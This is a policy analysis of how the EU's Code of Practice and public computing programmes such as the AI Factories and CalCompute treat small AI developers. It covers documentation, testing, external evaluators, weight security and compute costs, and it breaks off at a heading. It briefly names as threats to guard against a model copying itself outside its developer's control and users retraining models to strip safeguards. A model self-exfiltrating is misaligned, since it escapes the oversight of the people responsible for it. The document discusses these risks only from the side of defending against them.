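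Without a compulsory template, developers document their models unevenly. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, which found that only 44.2% had a model card, the customary description of a model. The cards also varied widely in structure and content. The EU's template seems to produce fuller answers from developers who use it, but few had used it before the AI Office could fine them for not doing so.

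Even with the template, the researchers found it hard to tell what an ideal answer would contain. Because its questions are open-ended, developers presented the same information in different ways. The Apertus team said the researchers' list of checks could help small and open developers fill in the summary. Publishing a few completed examples might therefore save small firms more time than shortening the list of domains.

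### Whether a form encourages box-ticking

Critics of documentation rules worry that developers will fill in every box and reveal nothing. For example, the Phi-4 document responds to a question about whether public data was used in training by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question.

A common template makes this kind of evasion easier to spot, because a reader can compare the answer with the question and with other developers' answers. Questions that ask for numbers are harder to evade. In the example above, the AI Office could multiply the parameters by the tokens and by six, and check the result against the company's figures for computation, chip-days and energy. A developer that understated its computation to stay below a threshold would have to falsify several other fields to match.

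The objection is stronger for the descriptive fields. The form requires a description of methods for detecting bias or unsuitable data, "if any", so a developer that did no such checks can write that it did none and still complete the form. Because the form is not public, a vague answer may also go unnoticed unless the AI Office requests the form. The Office can check whether a provider has filled in the training summary template correctly, but it will not examine individual works in the training data.

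Documenting a model is also different from assessing its dangers. A developer could truthfully fill in every field of the form without testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two models of the same size, trained with the same amount of computation, may differ greatly in what they can do and how easily users can get around their safeguards.

The recorded facts still have some value for safety. The compute figure shows whether a model has passed the threshold for systemic risk, and the field for earlier models lets the AI Office trace which products may have inherited a flaw. But someone has to run the dangerous-capability tests, interpret the results and decide whether the model is safe enough to release. A template can prompt a developer to record that decision but can't supply the expertise to make it. The Code covers this work in its safety and security chapter.

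## How the EU's safety and security code treats small providers

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the catastrophic-risk duties in only a few lines, and a provider could spend months working out what counts as an adequate test or adequate security. The voluntary Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments with detailed measures.

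SMEs and small mid-caps that sign the code get several concessions, mostly on paperwork and internal organisation. The testing and security commitments are almost the same for a company of 60 people as for one of 6,000.

### From the first plan to the incident report

A provider starts with a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing catastrophic risk. The provider divides each main risk into tiers according to what a model can do. For biological weapons, a low tier might cover models that repeat textbook knowledge, and a high tier models that can guide a beginner through the laboratory work. The provider must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.

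Every provider must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other risks and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.

The provider then tests the model. Testers must try to draw as much capability out of it as a determined criminal could, for instance by retraining it or using a version with few safeguards. They need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which a doctorate or three years of relevant work can show. Under the chapter, 20 business days is enough time for most tests.

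The provider uses the results to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, adds a safety margin for its own errors, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider may not go ahead until it has added safeguards, such as filters or restricted access, and reassessed the model.

The provider explains this decision in a Model Report, which it must normally submit to the AI Office by the day of release. The report covers the tests and their results, the safeguards, the security measures and any outside evaluation. The provider must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months.

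After release, the provider monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the model's weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

### Seven passages about small firms

The chapter mentions SMEs and small mid-caps in seven places.

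| Where | What a small signatory gets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (h) | Simplified compliance where proportionate, and possible exemption from some reporting | A principle only, because no commitment contains such an exemption |
| Measure 3.5, monitoring after release | May ask the AI Office for support or resources | Help |
| Commitment 7, Model Report | May give less detail | Simpler paperwork |
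| Measure 8.1, oversight | One board member can take the main responsibility instead of a committee | Simpler organisation |
| Measure 8.1, internal monitoring | One executive with this task is enough | May lower the duty |
| Measure 8.1, assurance | The board reviews risk management periodically, without an internal audit function | Lowers the duty somewhat |
| Appendix 3.5, outside evaluation | May ask the AI Office for support or resources | Help |

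The passage on internal monitoring could matter most for safety. In a large company, the executive who monitors risk cannot also run research or product development. A small company only has to give the monitoring task to at least one executive. The ban might still apply to small companies, since the text doesn't expressly lift it. If the ban doesn't apply, a head of research could end up checking the safety of their own model. A small firm can easily avoid this problem by giving the task to its finance or legal chief.

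All three passages in Measure 8.1 describe an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be good enough, but every provider must still decide who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from October, identifies this measure as the one most in need of clarification and provides a detailed checklist for it. For a company without a compliance department, this checklist may be more useful than permission to do without a committee.

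The concession on the Model Report is vague, because it lets a small firm cut detail only as far as its size and capacity make necessary. It probably saves less work than it seems to, since the firm can send a shorter report but has to do the same analysis. Commitment 10 has no concession for small firms, so they must still keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards and give them to the AI Office on request.

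The two offers of help concern some of the most expensive work, but the AI Office "may" provide support and doesn't have to. The text also doesn't specify whether support means money, computing time, staff or only advice, so a start-up can't budget for it.

### Who needs an outside evaluator

Every provider, however small, must run its own tests and also have qualified outsiders test the model for each systemic risk. The outsiders must be free of the provider's control and must not depend on it financially.

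A provider of any size can go without outside evaluators if it looked for them early but failed to appoint anyone qualified. The chapter's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission in its Model Report.

The text does not mention price, so a firm that turned down a qualified evaluator as too expensive would have trouble arguing that it couldn't find one. But a small firm could probably use the exception if bigger developers had already booked the few available specialists. Small firms might then go without outside testing more often than large ones, although they would have to leave a wider safety margin.

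A small firm may also find it hard to tell which external evaluators are qualified. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, in July 2026 the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Published scores would save a small firm some research, but strict scoring could leave it with fewer evaluators to choose from.

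Outside testing continues after release. The provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules. A small firm therefore pays for the evaluators' computing time and must keep the version with the fewest safeguards away from everyone else.

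### Models that are as safe as an earlier one

A provider can skip outside evaluation before and after release if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. It can also skip publishing summaries of its reports and making the six-monthly updates if the model passes this test for every risk. These exemptions reduce the duties themselves, but they depend on the model and are open to companies of every size.

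The reference model must have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment with a report to the AI Office. There must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The provider must then show three things about the new model:

- it creates no materially different scenario for harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk;
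- it has no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

In the FAR.AI talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains three models at once, which he names after Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can rely on the comparison with Opus when assessing Sonnet. This avoids a lot of repeated testing, but it helps companies that already have an assessed model.

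A newcomer has no earlier model of its own. It can use another developer's only if it knows enough about how that model works, what it can do and how its developer made it safe. The AI Office will assume the newcomer knows enough if it has everything it would need to do a full assessment itself, including the weights. A well-documented model that anyone can download is therefore its best option. If the newcomer knows less, it must leave a wide enough safety margin to make up for that.

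The allowance could weaken protection if the benchmarks miss a dangerous ability, or if the reference model was never properly assessed because it came out before July 2025. The conditions on scenarios and known differences reduce these risks. If the reference model later proves unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The allowance is still better targeted than one based on headcount, because a small firm with a more capable model can't use it.

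### A company of 60 people

Suppose a company with 60 employees and modest revenue, which make it an SME, trains its first large model using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It has signed the Code and plans to sell access online while keeping the weights private. It has no suitable reference model.

| Needed before release | What it may simplify | What it can borrow | What it must do itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | One board member in place of a committee | A template, and forecasts made with other developers | Set its risk tiers and justify them |
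| Risk scenarios and estimates | Nothing specific | Published research and incident databases | Apply them to its own model |
| Internal tests | Nothing specific | Published tests, shared methods and equipment | Find specialists and computing time |
| Outside tests | Nothing, but it may ask for help | Whatever the AI Office offers | Find evaluators and give them access |
| Safeguards | Nothing specific | Published techniques | Build them and try to break them |
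| Security | It may replace listed measures with equally effective ones | The data centre's guards and hardware | Control access, watch for intruders and respond |
| Model Report | Less detail | The outside evaluators' own reports | Explain why the risk is acceptable |

The company can start its Framework from a template by METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models. The template is in the public domain, and METR updated it a month after the Commission published the Code. It contains sample wording and blank sections on subjects such as risk tiers, security and testing standards. Using it saves drafting time, but copying another developer's tiers is useless unless the company can measure which tier its own model has reached.

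Cooperation could save small providers more than templates do. The chapter encourages providers to share testing methods and infrastructure, so five small developers could jointly pay for one set of cyberattack tests. Each would still have to run them on its own model and interpret the results.

The schedule may be as difficult as the budget. If the company leaves its call for evaluators open for 20 business days and then gives them another 20 for testing, the two steps take eight weeks, not counting time for contracts or for fixing what the evaluators find. It should therefore begin looking for evaluators well before it finishes training. A large developer with a standing contract can skip the four-week call.

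A developer of any size can send its Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The developer must immediately send an interim version explaining why the risks are acceptable and whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape. The delay helps small teams that can't write a long report during the week of a launch, but they still have to do the testing before the launch.

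### The cost of protecting the weights

The company can expect the least relief on security. Under Commitment 6, it must name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who already have major hacking infrastructure and spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The company must also protect the model from its own employees and guard against the model copying itself to systems outside the company's control.

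An attacker has the same budget even if the target employs only 60 people. If anything, a small developer with a valuable model is a more attractive target, since it probably has fewer people defending it.

The company must take ordinary precautions such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates. It must also keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, restrict physical access to the data centre and check the background of people who could reach them. It must regularly test its defences by having people try to break in, and have a security team that responds to alerts. The chapter allows alternatives to most of these measures if they achieve the same objective, and the company can add protection in stages as the model becomes more capable.

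There seems to be no published estimate of what this costs a small developer, but the cost of the security team can be roughly calculated. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes five people working about 35 hours each. If each costs €120,000 a year, the team costs €600,000 a year, about 60% of the €981,000 that The Future Society estimated for testing and documenting a model of 10^25 FLOP. Five people are 8% of this company's workforce, but would be 0.1% of a workforce of 5,000.

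The chapter requires a timely response but not a night shift. The company could also hire a monitoring service that shares its staff among many customers, and a cloud provider can supply guarded buildings and secure hardware. But outsiders can't decide which researchers need access to the weights. In a small team where everyone does a bit of everything, limiting that access may slow the work as well as cost money.

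Two rules open to companies of every size could remove the cost entirely. One exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would have little use for the weaker model. A small developer just above the EU's threshold may well qualify, and the exemption could help it more than all seven passages on small firms combined.

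The company takes a risk if it compares the models too broadly. A model that is weaker overall may still be better at designing viruses because its developer trained it on biological data. The text refers only to the models' "capabilities" and, unlike the rule on similarly safe models, doesn't require a comparison for each risk. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the company would be relying on the AI Office's acceptance of the Code.

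The security commitment also ends once a developer publishes the model's weights, so a company could save money by doing so. It would first have to judge the model's risk acceptable with the weights public, which is harder because users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards and the company can't take it back.

### Whether small firms get too much relief or too little

The trade group CCIA objected to California's lighter rules because they depend on developer size rather than model risk. The same objection applies to any relief the EU chapter gives small firms.

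The drafters mostly avoided this problem by keeping the full standards for tests, safeguards and security, and by basing the largest reliefs on what a model can do. The objection still applies to the less independent monitoring inside small firms and to their shorter Model Reports.

Shorter reports could be a weakness. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that safety depends on decisions such as what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. She writes that providers make these decisions by their own criteria and don't have to disclose them as decisions, so she proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible. A small firm that cuts detail from its report could easily cut the reasons for these decisions. The AI Office can still ask for the reasons, because signatories must keep track of their key decisions, but it has to know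 what to ask. It would be safer to let small firms shorten the descriptions but require the reasoning in full.

Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and three other members of the European Parliament alleged that the final text weakened the chapter's provisions on assessing and reducing risk. They did not single out small firms, and if they were right, the weaker provisions would matter more for the big developers that build most of the models the chapter covers.

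CCIA's Boniface de Champris made the opposite complaint, that the Code was too prescriptive and went beyond the AI Act. He conceded that the drafters had streamlined the safety and security measures, and he directed his more specific criticism at copyright. CCIA has opposed both lighter rules for small developers in California and heavier rules for signatories in Europe, and both positions suit its large members.

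Complying with the Code is easier for companies that already do much of the work than for the 60-person company, which has to start from scratch. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the Code's third draft with those that leading developers had already adopted voluntarily. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety and security work fits the Code.

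The timetable also favours established developers. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but a newcomer's first model must comply from the day of release.

Supporters can reply that the chapter is meant to push developers towards safer practices, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) praises it for giving them a powerful incentive to adopt them. That is a good reason not to relax the tests for a small firm, but it doesn't settle who should pay for them. The chapter already lets the AI Office share the cost by providing resources. If the Office committed to providing a certain amount of testing time for each small provider, it would make entry cheaper without weakening any duty.

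### Enforcement since August 2026

When the AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, it asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. One set of requests covered security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release, Mondaq reports. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the requests came a few weeks after a series of cybersecurity incidents at large AI developers.

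The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear whether any of them was small. Outside evaluation and monitoring are also the two subjects on which small signatories may ask the AI Office for help. A small firm would be wise to ask early and keep a record of the answer, since the Office may later ask what the firm did. There seems to be no public account yet of a firm receiving this help.

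The AI Office has also made it harder for newcomers to rely on marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer accept a danger because other models already create it. A firm behind the frontier would naturally want to make this argument. At a July meeting with the Code's signatories, the Office took the view that developers may rely on such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. A small firm can still use the chapter's own rules on similarly safe models and on models weaker than a downloadable one, but it can't justify a risk just by pointing to a competitor's model.

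CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the same meeting, the Office discussed how information about real-world use could add to the tests that developers run before release. A small developer has fewer users to monitor, but it still needs someone who can recognise a dangerous pattern in the data.

No small provider seems to have published a Framework under the chapter. Some may have written one privately, because the chapter requires a public summary only where necessary for dealing with systemic risk. Most small signatories probably have no model in this class and so don't need a Framework. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the first review is due by July 2027. If no small provider has gone through the whole process by then, the Office will have to judge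 the concessions without having seen them used.

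## Public computing already in use: EU AI Factories and national programmes

The AI Office may give small providers resources for outside evaluation and monitoring, but it is not yet clear what it would offer. Other public bodies already give AI firms free computing time, sometimes millions of hours at once. A developer can use that time to train a model, which makes it cheaper to enter the market, or to test whether a finished model is dangerous, which makes it cheaper to meet the catastrophic-risk duties.

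The EU gives out computing time through its AI Factories, supercomputing centres with staff who help firms use the machines. The factories belong to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and 38 participating states buy and run supercomputers. EuroHPC has chosen 19 factories and 13 "antennas", which connect local firms to a machine in another country. According to the European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026), they were "gradually becoming operational" in June 2026. Romania's factory project started only in September, as the technology site Playtech reports in *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026).

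### How a small firm gets time on a machine

The 25-person company in the documentation example trained its 8-billion-parameter model with 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which took about 200,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Suppose the company wants to train its next model of the same size on a public machine.

A small AI company can apply for industrial access if it is based in a member state or an associated country. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* lists the United Kingdom, Israel and Tunisia among the eligible countries. SMEs pay nothing. Larger firms pay for what they use, according to *Access calls for AI Factories* from LUMI, the Finnish centre. Free access depends on SME status rather than financial need, so a start-up with rich investors could also qualify.

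The company must then choose one of three tracks.

| Track | GPU-hours | Length of grant | Time to a decision | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days | Technical feasibility |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days | Technical feasibility |
| Large Scale | From 50,000 to between 2.4 and about 4 million | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after a cut-off date | Feasibility, innovation and impact |

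Most of these limits come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a presentation from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations. It gives a maximum of 2.4 million GPU-hours for a Large Scale project. The official call, *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, as copied on the grants website Granted, includes an example of 4,644,864 GPU-hours on Spain's MareNostrum 5. But the same example allows a project only 339,000 hours a month, and no grant lasts more than a year, so the real maximum on that machine is probably about 4.07 million.

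Our company needs the Large Scale track, which has two cut-off dates a month. Even if it just misses one, it should get an answer in about a month, while a sandbox authority can take three. A quick decision doesn't guarantee that a machine will be available, though. *Granted* reports that MareNostrum 5 and the main part of LUMI had stopped taking new projects because of exceptionally high demand.

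Industry also competes with scientists for computing time. Industrial innovation gets up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of the machines, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025), an industry body for AI, data and robotics. Winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, get priority access without further evaluation.

In return for computing time, users generally agree to acknowledge it in their publications, contribute to events that publicise the results and submit a final report.

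### How much has reached small firms

EuroHPC awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects between December 2021 and January 2026, according to *AI Factories Update* (Axner, 2026). A node is a computer that may contain several AI chips or none, so this figure can't be converted into GPU-hours. EuroHPC does not seem to have published how much of the total went to SMEs.

Some individual awards are public. EuroHPC JU (2025) reports that four start-ups won a total of 8 million GPU-hours and €1 million in a competition called the Large AI Grand Challenge. Under the rules in AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, each winner could receive 2 million hours and €250,000, and had a year to develop its proposed model. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a consortium of research organisations and computing centres that builds open language models, received a larger grant of more than 10 million hours, spread over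 four supercomputers. Because it is not a start-up, its grant is weak evidence of what a start-up can expect.

None of these figures shows whether free computing time brought new firms into the market. The strongest applicants might have found investors anyway, the same selection problem economists faced in studying the British financial sandbox. EuroHPC may eventually have better evidence. It is offering €25 million for a project to coordinate the factories, whose tasks include finding common indicators of the factories' impact, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database.

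### The American and British programmes

The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot pools computing time, data and software from federal agencies and private companies, and by 2025 it had supported several hundred research teams. Most users are academics. Start-ups and small businesses can apply only if they already have a federal grant, which excludes most new AI companies.

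Britain's AI Research Resource is more like the EU programme, because small companies can apply as well as academics. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and a second machine in Cambridge has about a thousand Intel chips. The British government also promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to these machines. The institute does the safety testing itself, so this access helps a small developer only if the institute chooses to test that developer's model.

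### How large a model a grant can train

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. The number of GPU-hours a training run needs is therefore:

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, where California's rules for frontier developers begin, would take about 69 million GPU-hours by this calculation, or nearly eight years on 1,000 chips. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 6.9 million GPU-hours.

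| Grant | GPU-hours | Most it could train (FLOP) | Share of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 7.2 × 10^21 | 0.007% |
| Fast Lane, maximum | 50,000 | 7.2 × 10^22 | 0.07% |
| Grand Challenge award | 2 million | 2.9 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Large Scale, maximum in the Czech presentation | 2.4 million | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5% |
| Large Scale, MareNostrum 5 for a year | 4.07 million | 5.9 × 10^24 | 6% |
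| OpenEuroLLM | 10 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | 14% |

The table's figures hold only if every chip is as fast as an H100 and the developer uses every hour for one successful run. Developers actually spend many hours on experiments and failed attempts. Some machines also have older chips. Italy's Leonardo uses A100s, which are roughly a third as fast as H100s, so 2 million hours there would be enough to train a model with about 10^24 FLOP.

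Our 25-person company could train its whole model on a Large Scale grant and save about €400,000, at the €2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. For a firm of that size, the grant is probably worth more than any template or helpdesk. The company would still have to produce the model documentation the EU requires, but its model would be far below the threshold for the catastrophic-risk duties.

The same is true of almost anything a firm could train from scratch on an ordinary grant. One exception is when a firm modifies someone else's systemic-risk model heavily enough to take on the duties in Article 55. If the original model took 10^25 FLOP to train, the one-third threshold is about 2.3 million GPU-hours, which the largest grants just cover.

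The 60-person company in the previous section trained its model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That takes about 14 million GPU-hours and would cost €28 million at the same price. The largest ordinary grant would cover less than a third of this. It might help a company that had already raised most of the money, but a company with no money still couldn't enter the market at this level.

Larger machines alone would not change this, because EuroHPC divides them among so many users. Axner counts 30,324 AI chips already installed and another 27,104 on the way. If EuroHPC controlled half the time on all of them, matching the EU's share of the cost of the bigger machines, and gave industry the full 30% of that half, industry would have about 75 million GPU-hours a year. One run of 10^26 FLOP would use more than 90% of that, even if every chip were as fast as an H100 and never broke down.

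A text from the Council of the EU (2025) describes even the most advanced AI Factories, with up to 25,000 chips, as "only capable of developing middle-range AI models". But a developer with sole use of all 25,000 chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in under four months. For now, the allocation rules do as much as the hardware to prevent small firms from training frontier models on public machines.

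### Gigafactories would make frontier training possible

The EU is looking for companies to build as many as seven much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of EU and national money. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, businesses of all sizes should be able to use them to train, adapt and run frontier models. The largest projects must eventually have at least four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI Factory. If that factory has 25,000, the largest gigafactories would need at least 100,000, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month. A developer using a tenth of those 100,000 chips could finish the run in under ten months.

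Bids are due by 3 December 2026 for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones, according to Playtech. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the sites should open within 18 months of the contracts being signed, so small firms are unlikely to train models there before 2028. EuroHPC and the participating states will buy computing time from the consortia that build the sites. The benefit to small firms will depend on how much time these public buyers get and how they share it out, which doesn't seem to be settled yet.

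### Safety testing needs far less computing

No one seems to have published a figure for the computing needed to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the 60-person company's model has 200 billion parameters, and testers make 10,000 attempts to get dangerous help from it. If each attempt uses 100,000 tokens, the tests use a billion tokens in total.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the tests need 4 × 10^20 operations. Chips are usually less efficient at running a model than at training one. At a tenth of the training speed, the tests would take about 2,800 GPU-hours.

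Testers may also retrain the model to draw out more of its abilities. Ten rounds of retraining, each on a billion tokens, would add about 8,300 GPU-hours, assuming six operations per parameter for each token.

The total is about 11,000 GPU-hours, or 0.08% of what the company used to train the model. It fits easily within a Fast Lane grant. The real figure could be much higher, particularly if the tests involve AI agents that work on a task for days. But a Large Scale grant could cover even a hundred times as much, or 1.1 million hours.

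At €2 an hour, 11,000 hours cost €22,000. The Future Society estimated that the staff who run the internal tests on a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would cost €483,000. Free computing time would therefore reduce the testing bill only slightly, unless the tests were far larger than in this example. The AI Factories offer expert support, but mainly from people who know how to run software on a supercomputer. A firm that needs a biologist to judge whether its model gives useful advice on growing a virus must find one elsewhere.

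### What the programmes pay for

The AI Factories mainly support training and product development. EuroHPC JU (2025) lists the purposes as training large general-purpose models and the "development, testing, and validation of emerging AI applications". A test for dangerous capabilities could probably count as validation, and Fast Lane applicants don't have to compete on innovation or impact. But no track is reserved for safety tests, and a developer can't be sure its application will qualify.

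Moving a finished model to a public machine could also create a security problem. The controls on weights in the EU's safety and security chapter are harder to apply on a supercomputer shared with many other users. A developer that trained its model elsewhere might prefer to pay €22,000 and run the tests where the weights are already stored.

A well-protected public site could reduce the cost of security. The EU plans to give gigafactory users "dedicated secure cloud user access environments", according to ITPro. If these met the standard in the safety and security chapter, a small developer could train, test and store its model in one place without building its own defences. That could save it far more money than the free testing time would.

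### Should safety be a condition of free computing?

EuroHPC JU's list of general conditions doesn't include a risk assessment, a safety plan or a test for dangerous capabilities, though individual calls can add terms. The law that created the AI Factories puts them under the heading of trustworthy and ethical AI, and the €25 million coordination project is meant to "promote trustworthiness and compliance", according to ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU launches call for proposals to strengthen European AI ecosystem* (2026). Neither the law nor the project makes access depend on how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The American and British programmes don't seem to have such a condition either, although both have supported research on AI safety.

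The case for a condition is that the state has unusual leverage before training starts. Once a developer has trained a model, a regulator has to find out about it, request documents and perhaps threaten a fine. The operator of a public machine already knows who is training what and can stop the job. Granted estimates that a Large Scale grant could be worth over $15 million at commercial prices, so a small firm would probably accept demanding terms to get one.

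EuroHPC could limit the safety condition to training runs that come close to 10^25 FLOP and to modifications of models that already have systemic risk. Most applicants would then be exempt. A firm that trains a small translation model, for example, shouldn't have to write a plan about biological weapons to get 5,000 GPU-hours. Developers who are covered would show before training how they will test the model and protect its weights. EuroHPC could set aside 1% of the grant for the tests. On a grant of 4.07 million hours, that would be 40,700 hours, nearly four times the 11,000 in the example above. EuroHPC could also hold back the last part of the computing time until the developer had reported the test results, since Large Scale users already submit progress reports.

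In the EU, developers at this level must comply with Article 55 anyway, so a safety condition on public computing access would mostly make them do the work earlier and make it easier to check. In a country without such duties, the condition would be the only safety requirement the developer faced. The rules for CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, could add some of the requirements that SB 53 does not impose on smaller frontier developers.

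A more basic objection is that governments shouldn't subsidise frontier training at all, because every new frontier developer is another company that could release a dangerous model or have its weights stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. The chance of at least one failure that year is 9.6% with five developers and 14.9% with eight. Subsidies can therefore make the public less safe even if the law is just as strong as before and every developer complies with it.

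If these firms would have trained their models on commercial machines anyway, the grants added no risk, but they didn't help anyone enter the market either. A better defence of the grants is that a government can make the developers it supports safer than the average one by requiring tests and providing secure machines. Whether that makes up for the larger number of developers depends on how much the conditions reduce each one's risk. In the example, eight developers would be no more likely than five to have a failure if each cut its own risk from 2% to about 1.25%.

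The objection is weak for the present AI Factories, because an ordinary grant is too small to create a frontier developer, but it matters much more for the gigafactories. EuroHPC and the member states could still add safety conditions to the rules for the computing time they buy. This would be easier before the first users arrive than after a company has built its business on unconditional access.

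## CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster

SB 53, the law that introduced California's duties on catastrophic AI risk, also contains a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The duties have applied since January 2026, but CalCompute still has no computers, and the state doesn't seem to have funded even the first step, a report on how to build it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

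State Senator Scott Wiener first proposed CalCompute in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write safety plans and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected to its safety rules, which he thought singled out models for their size and cost without considering how people would use them.

Wiener brought the cluster back in SB 53 the following year. According to official documents listed by the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, SB 53 was a bill about whistleblowers and public computing when a Senate committee analysed it in April 2025. Wiener expanded it into a transparency bill in July, on the advice of the expert group that Newsom had convened. CalCompute was therefore in the bill before most of the safety duties, and was not added later to make them more acceptable.

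Supporters of the pairing expected the duties to restrain the largest developers and the cluster to give others a chance to build and study advanced models. Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025), a report by the American business news programme, describes CalCompute as a cluster for start-ups and non-profit researchers. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the programme that even the best-equipped universities typically have only a few hundred advanced chips. The big technology companies have hundreds of thousands.

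Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argued for safety research in particular. Commercial frontier models are all closed to some extent, so outsiders can't experiment freely on how to stop a model from giving instructions for a biological weapon. EleutherAI built its own models to study that question, using grants and donated cloud services. Biderman also thinks companies may not disclose findings that could expose them to regulation or lawsuits.

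This kind of research could help small developers indirectly. If a university team used CalCompute to find a cheap way of keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of a model and published the method, a company with 60 employees could adopt it without applying for computing time. But the saving would depend on what researchers chose to study and whether their methods worked on other developers' models.

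### What the statute sets up

SB 53's CalCompute provision, section 11546.8 of the Government Code, calls for a 14-member consortium within the Government Operations Agency to plan the cluster.

| Members | Background | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | University of California, other research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
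| 3 | Labour organisations whose members the project affects | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups | Senate Rules Committee |

The law reserves no seat for an AI company of any size, although one of the experts could work for one. It also reserves no seat for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. The people designing the cluster may therefore know little about which rules developers struggle to follow.

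The consortium must plan for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with staff to run it and to train and support its users. It must also make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. The ownership requirement seems to rule out renting computing time from a commercial cloud company and passing it on to users, which would be the quickest way to provide it.

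By 1 January 2027 the agency must send the legislature the consortium's report, which has to cover:

- the public, private and non-profit cloud computing that California already has;
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money;
- who should govern and operate it;
- the rules for using it, including how to choose users and projects;
- the state's technology workforce and fair routes into it;
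- any proposed partnerships or contracts with companies and other outside bodies;
- how CalCompute can give priority to existing public employees.

The consortium dissolves once the legislature receives the report. The section doesn't require the state to build what the consortium recommends, so legislators would have to decide on the cluster and its budget separately.

### No sign of the money

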